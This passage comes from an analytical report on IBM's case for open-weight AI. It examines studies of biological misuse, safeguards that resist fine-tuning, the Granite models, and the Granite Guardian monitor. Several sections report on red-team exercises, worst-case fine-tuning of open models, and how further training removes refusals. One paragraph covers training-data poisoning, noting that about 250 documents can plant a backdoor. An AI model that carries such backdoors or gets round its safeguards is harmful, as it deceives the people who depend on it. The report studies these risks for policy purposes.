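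They tested this on short professional biographies. The model had to still identify a person's profession but become useless for identifying gender, which stood in for a harmful task. The researchers first replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. A test attacker then had 50 attempts to find the best training settings. The protected model gave this attacker almost no advantage over an untrained one, and it could still classify professions. An older, simpler method gave no protection.

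The result is promising, but IBM overstated it. To save computing costs, Henderson and colleagues used BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters that was far behind the most advanced models of 2022. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, and the researchers left larger models and stronger attacks to future work. IBM was right that public weights make this kind of academic research easier. But it did not mention the researchers' view that unrestricted release "comes at some cost to safety", which was why they wanted such safeguards.

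### The RAND study

On biological risk, IBM cited a March 2024 RAND article. According to IBM, RAND had found that leading AI models gave bad actors no advantage over simple Google searches. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is the full study.

The study had 12 teams of three researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and for operational feasibility. The plan's viability score was the geometric mean of the two, which penalises a plan that is strong on one and weak on the other.

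| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A p-value of 0.64 means that, if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The study found no sign that the models helped, and all of these plans had serious flaws. However, with so few teams, it could only have detected a difference of about one point or more. Differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a model. Three extra teams with unusual mixes of skills produced both the best plan and the worst, and the best one owed its score mainly to careful reading of published research.

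This supports a weaker version of IBM's claim. Two models from 2023 did not measurably improve the plans of people who already had internet access and weeks to use it. But IBM wrote that leading models offered no advantage, and did not mention that the models were 18 months old. The phrase "simple Google searches" also poorly describes up to 240 hours of work by a team of researchers.

The bigger problem is that the study provides little evidence about open weights. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. Refusals are a much weaker obstacle in an open model, and Mouton and colleagues did not examine fine-tuned models or models without safeguards. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

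Other evidence from the period gave IBM some support. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy on biological threat tasks. Walsh noted that even this might overstate the danger, because participants only had to find information, not make anything. Critics disputed OpenAI's statistics, arguing that a correction had made it harder for a difference to count as significant.

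On 3 February 2025, shortly before IBM filed, RAND also posted a more worried assessment that had already appeared in *Nature*. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how far GPT-4o could help people with practical laboratory work, which the 2023 exercise had left out.

### Newer evidence on open weights

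Later in 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged the reassuring studies in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They judged that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through the written steps for recreating a known virus. One of the three was Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that was already public when IBM filed. They assessed the models' answers and did not have novices attempt the work, so this is evidence about knowledge, not about successful attacks. It is still more recent and more relevant than the test IBM cited.

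OpenAI addressed open weights most directly in August 2025, as it prepared to release its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks, to see what a determined attacker could achieve. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. OpenAI used these results to justify the release.

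OpenAI was judging its own product, and the finding applies to one model at one time. But the study answers much of the Alliance's complaint that developers had no protocol to follow. A developer can test the worst version of a model that it knows how to make before deciding whether to release the weights. It can do this without predicting every use, but the testing takes money and expertise, and small developers would probably need help.

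Researchers have also made progress on safeguards that survive modification. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. This was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering would probably work less well against cyberattacks, because the skills involved overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

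*Deep Ignorance* is much better evidence for IBM than the study IBM cited. It used far larger models, tested them against sustained attacks, and has published results that others can examine. It also makes IBM's interest in training data more important. In its 2025 filing, IBM argued that knowing where training data comes from builds more trust than limiting access to weights. That knowledge alone won't stop misuse, but a developer that knows its data well can choose what to leave out.

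### China and the positions of 2026

Competition with China became much more prominent in the filings in 2025. IBM argued that the country leading the open-source AI ecosystem would have considerable influence abroad, and wanted the government to promote American open models through "AI diplomacy". The Alliance warned that export controls on open models would hurt American companies without stopping adversaries from developing their own AI.

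This argument is in some tension with the usual case for openness. IBM and the Alliance value open models partly because their developers can't control what users do with them, so it isn't obvious how such models would give the United States influence. The most plausible mechanism is that users come to depend on a company's free tools, an effect that Widder, West and Whittaker had criticised and that IBM presented as a benefit to the country.

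The Alliance's argument about export controls is strong where Chinese developers already publish comparable models, since a restriction would give up the benefits of release for little protection. It is weak for a model well ahead of anything in China, because publishing the weights would give everyone access to the more advanced model. IBM's proposal went further than the Alliance's. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule had controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights and exempted open ones. IBM wanted future controls to exclude all weights and focus on hardware. Henderson and colleagues, whom IBM cited in the same filing, had warned that hardware controls do little to stop people adapting a model once they have its weights. They also reported another researcher's view that controls on general-purpose models would fail, much as controls on pirated software do.

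The Trump administration's Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models, broadly as IBM and the Alliance had hoped. By 2026 some politicians were more worried about Americans using Chinese models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Their support for American open models is close to IBM's 2025 request, but the proposed restrictions fit less well with IBM's principle because they would restrict models by origin as well as by use.

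IBM's main new commitment in 2026 was to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate coalition that Nvidia launched in July with more than 35 founding members. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, IBM joined alongside Microsoft, Cisco and Palantir, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed out. Neither Nvidia nor Microsoft was part of the AI Alliance when it launched in 2023.

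NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* said that the coalition's members would use open technologies to fix and disclose software vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that NVIDIA also contributed NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) easier to test and audit.

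Open weights help security teams, who can run a model on their own machines and search confidential code for flaws without sending the code to another company. An attacker can use the same model just as privately to search for the same flaws. Which of them benefits more depends largely on how quickly organisations fix the flaws the models find, and many hospitals, local governments and small companies are slow to install updates.

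## IBM's Granite models

Granite is IBM's own family of foundation models, so it shows how far the company follows the advice it gives to governments and competitors.

### From a closed model to free downloads

IBM launched the first Granite model, which had 13 billion parameters, in September 2023 on watsonx, its commercial AI platform. Customers could use the model there but could not download its weights. IBM was more open about the data, and its subsidiary Red Hat has published a breakdown of the datasets behind the first version. IBM was still keeping its main language model closed when Gil made his case for open AI in December 2023. It began releasing the weights of Granite language models in the spring of 2024, some months after the AI Alliance's launch.

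One of IBM's early open releases was a set of code models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, trained on 116 programming languages, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story*. IBM has since added models for documents, speech, search and forecasting, many of them tiny by industry standards. Its newest language models, described in IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, came out on 25 August 2026 with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. On 2 December, Local Model Watch's *「granite-vision-5.0-4b-GGUF」4Bの文書理解ビジョン言語モデル* (2026) reported the release of Granite Vision 5.0, a document-reading model that can run on a graphics card with about 4 GB of memory.

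IBM released nearly all of these models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, even as part of a closed product. One exception is a speech model that IBM trained on restricted data and released only for non-commercial use.

IBM has changed Granite's architecture more than once. Most language models are transformers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones, so long documents take much more computation. Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, combined transformer layers with Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text and needs less memory. Its 32-billion-parameter version also used only about 9 billion parameters for any one token. With Granite 4.1, IBM returned to an ordinary transformer that uses all its parameters for every token. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* reports that the new 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat the older 32-billion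 one. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* credits better data and more careful training stages. Granite 4.2 keeps the simpler design and can reason step by step before it answers.

### IBM's score for transparency

IBM discloses far more about its models than most developers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72. The average was about 41, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

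Publishing weights does not guarantee this kind of openness. IBM and AI21 Labs, another developer of open models, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also publish weights but averaged 30, about the same as several closed developers.

The Index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer could score 100 with a model that gives instructions for making nerve gas, as long as it described the model fully. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, one indicator covers how outside researchers can get free access to a company's hosted models. IBM answered that it had no application process for the general public and got the point, because admitting this counts as disclosure. It got three more points on questions about the people who create training data by stating that it had not acquired any new human-made data.

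Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve their disclosures. IBM deserves credit for doing that work, but a low score can partly reflect a company's unwillingness to take part.

### Can disclosed data reveal tampering?

David Cox, who leads AI models at IBM Research, argued in *Open Source Wins* that training on compromised data can easily poison a model, and that countries distrust one another's models. "Genuinely open development solves that," he wrote, because everyone knows what the training data was and how the developer obtained it.

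To check a model this way, an outsider would have to

- learn which datasets the developer used,
- obtain them,
- find anything malicious in them, and
- confirm that the developer trained the model on those datasets and nothing else.

IBM's disclosures for Granite 3.0 help greatly with the first step and partly with the second. IBM named its largest sources and linked to the public datasets, but it does not distribute the training data because of licensing restrictions. Some datasets IBM compiled are not public. Schellman, an independent auditor, had direct access, but used it to certify IBM's management practices.

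The other two steps, checking the training data for poisoning and confirming that the weights came from that data, are much harder. Granite 3.0's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 12 trillion tokens, and an attacker may need to poison very few of them. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Confirming that the weights came from the stated data would mean repeating the training. IBM put the cost of the final training run at about $2 million, and even a faithful repeat would not produce identical weights.

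Synthetic data leaves another gap in IBM's disclosure. IBM generated some of Granite's training data with Mixtral models from the French company Mistral, which was among the three lowest scorers in the Index. IBM's list includes Mixtral as a source of this data, but not the data Mixtral was trained on. For Granite 4.2, IBM used about a trillion tokens of synthetic code that it generated with OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

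Cox therefore claims too much when he says that openness solves the problem, but disclosure does have a more modest use. If someone discovers that a public dataset contained poisoned pages, Granite 3.0's users can look up whether IBM used it, which they couldn't do if the training data were secret. Software companies keep a "bill of materials" for much the same reason. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* presents machine-readable disclosures for Granite 4.0 as a first step towards a bill of materials for AI.

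IBM has been slower to provide this information for its newer models. On 9 September 2026, Kili Technology found that IBM had still not named the datasets for Granite 4.1 or 4.2. IBM had given categories such as "Code" and "Technical", and said in a GitHub folder that the full disclosures were coming. IBM's *Granite 4.2* documentation page already advertised "full transparency disclosures". IBM had published a lot about these models, including the proportions of each kind of data, the order of the training stages and the synthetic code itself, but without the dataset names, nobody could make even the simple check described above. IBM earned its score of 95 largely through its disclosures about earlier models.

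### Safety measures before and after download

IBM starts with the training data. In its answers for the Index, it described removing code without a permissive licence and pages from websites known for pirated or harmful content. It then extracts the text, keeps 12 languages, removes duplicates, filters out malware and hateful, abusive or profane language, and finally discards low-quality text. These steps should make the model less likely to produce abuse, but IBM's list includes no filter for dangerous knowledge about biology or chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering out such knowledge held up well against further training.

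IBM then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Safety examples made up about 58,000 (0.8%) of the roughly 7.2 million samples IBM used to fine-tune Granite 4.2. In the last stage of training, IBM also rewarded the model for resisting jailbreaks and refusing when appropriate. IBM reported results on three safety tests for the previous generation, Granite 4.1, though these apply only to unmodified copies of the models. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 96 out of 100 on SALAD-Bench, 86 on AttaQ and 78 on the Tulu 3 safety tests, where the smallest model scored 67.

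Granite Guardian is a model that checks the requests and answers of other models. An application first sends the user's request to Guardian and specifies a risk to check for, such as abusive language. If Guardian finds no problem, the main model writes an answer, which Guardian can also check before the user sees it. The application decides what to do about a warning. In February 2025, IBM introduced smaller Guardian models that also output a confidence level (IBM, 2025). Guardian 4.1 checks for social bias, hateful or abusive language, invented facts and risks from AI agents, according to Kili Technology.

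Inkit Padhi and colleagues at IBM tested the first version of Guardian in *Granite Guardian* (2024). On public datasets of labeled prompts and answers, it scored an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.871, which means it would give a randomly chosen harmful example a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 87% of the time. It scored 0.854 at spotting answers that their source documents did not support. Random guessing would score 0.5. This performance is useful, but Guardian still makes plenty of mistakes, and each operator has to choose how high a score should trigger a block. A stricter setting catches more harm but also blocks more innocent requests.

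Around the release of Granite 4.0, IBM began signing the model files cryptographically so that users can confirm that a file came from IBM and is unaltered. It obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI development, after a months-long audit. It also set up a bug bounty with HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers.

Most of these measures protect honest users far better than they protect the public from a malicious one.

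| Measure | Effect once someone has changed the model |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Missing knowledge stays missing until someone adds it back, but IBM mainly filters for abuse, malware and quality |
| Training to refuse | More training can remove it |
| Granite Guardian | Works only if the person running the model chooses to use it |
| Signed files | The signature no longer matches the changed file, which warns other people but does not stop the changed model from running |
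| ISO 42001 certification | Covers IBM's management of its own work, not what others do with the model |
| Bug bounty | Fixes reach only people who install a newer version |

A bank that builds on Granite has good reasons to check the signature, run Guardian and install updates, but someone who wants to write phishing emails can skip all three. The main protection left against that person is the model's limited ability.

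IBM Research says it is also working with Hirundo on "machine unlearning", which alters a trained model to reduce unwanted output. This would change the weights, so a downloaded copy would start with the protection in place. IBM would need to test whether the protection survives further training.

### How large the models are

A common formula gives a good estimate of the computing power that goes into training:

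training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training process works out how to adjust the weights. For Granite 3.0's 8-billion-parameter model, the formula gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ operations.

IBM's own estimate, based on the measured speed of its chips, was 5.66 × 10²³, only 2% lower. For the largest Granite 4.2 model, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the result is 2.7 × 10²⁴.

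For comparison, President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models.

| Model | Training operations | EU threshold ÷ model | 2023 US threshold ÷ model |
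|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0, 8 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 17 | 174 |
| Granite 4.2, 30 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 | 37 |

The figure for Granite 4.2 leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. IBM has not published a total for that stage. The model would reach the EU threshold only if reinforcement learning used about 2.7 times as much computing power as the rest of the training.

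Of the three models, only the largest reaches the "tens of billions of parameters" in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the definition also required dangerous abilities. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether a model can complete tasks using a computer's command line. The 30-billion-parameter model completed 29% of them in IBM's tests, which does not suggest expert hacking ability.

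These numbers could be falsely reassuring, because small models are improving quickly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 3-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.2 scored 54.8%, while the 30-billion-parameter version of its predecessor, Granite 4.1, scored 45.8%. Both models had initial training on about the same number of tokens. Part of the gain comes from reasoning at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use. The comparison supports the Alliance's objection to legal thresholds based on computing power. It also means that developers can't assume a model is safe to release just because it is small.

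Granite shows that a large, cautious company can publish useful models under a permissive licence, document them unusually well and keep its business customers. Its clean record provides very little evidence about the safety of releasing frontier models, because Granite models are far below the frontier and people who want to cause harm can download stronger open-weight models from other developers.

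### Who uses Granite

Granite has clearly attracted interest, but there is less evidence of serious commercial use. On 1 December 2026, IBM's Hugging Face page *Granite 4.2 Language Models* showed about a million downloads across 24 versions. About 80% of the downloads were in GGUF, a format that people often use to run models on their own computers. Download counts are a rough guide to use, since automated systems may fetch the same file many times and many people try a model only once.

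The accounting firm EY and the defence company Lockheed Martin tested Granite 4.0 before its release, though this does not show that they adopted it. IBM also lists the US Open tennis tournament among the customers on its Granite page. All three are large organisations, whereas IBM told NTIA that open models would benefit small firms. Start-ups may well be using Granite without announcing it, because the licence does not require them to tell IBM.

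Independent evidence of Granite 4.2's quality was also limited soon after its launch. Kili Technology found no independent reproduction of IBM's main benchmark results as of 9 September 2026. IBM's best-known figure was that its largest model solved 57% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. *IBM releases Granite 4.2* (van Weelie, 2026) noted that a rival open model of similar size did better on coding.

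### How IBM makes money from free models

IBM gives Granite away and sells the software, consulting and hosting that companies need to use AI. Free models help this business because a client that pays less for the model has more to spend on the rest. Other companies' free models can help in the same way. On 11 August 2026, IBM (2026) announced a $240 million agreement with Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers. IBM will host a large cluster of Nvidia chips for Together AI, and the cluster should be available in early 2027.

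Two days later, IBM (2026) announced a partnership to deploy OpenAI's closed models. IBM is building GPT-5.6 and other OpenAI products into its consultants' platform, and plans to train thousands of consultants and engineers to work with them. IBM charges businesses for this integration, and Andy Baldwin, who leads IBM Consulting, said the challenge for businesses "is not access to AI technologies" but integrating them securely and at scale.

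The partnership is compatible with IBM's support for open models. A company can believe that open and closed models should coexist, and IBM has asked governments to regulate uses of both in the same way. Many clients will want the strongest model for some tasks, and Granite is not that model. But the deal fits awkwardly with Cox's hope that open AI "ultimately wins". He warned against depending on a proprietary model that becomes critical infrastructure, and IBM is now helping clients build OpenAI's models into their finance, procurement and personnel work.

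IBM's business benefits from cheap and plentiful models, and depends less on whether the most powerful models are open. This makes IBM a less partisan advocate than a company that sells only open or only closed models. It also means IBM has argued for the freedom to release powerful models without having had to decide whether to publish a frontier model of its own.
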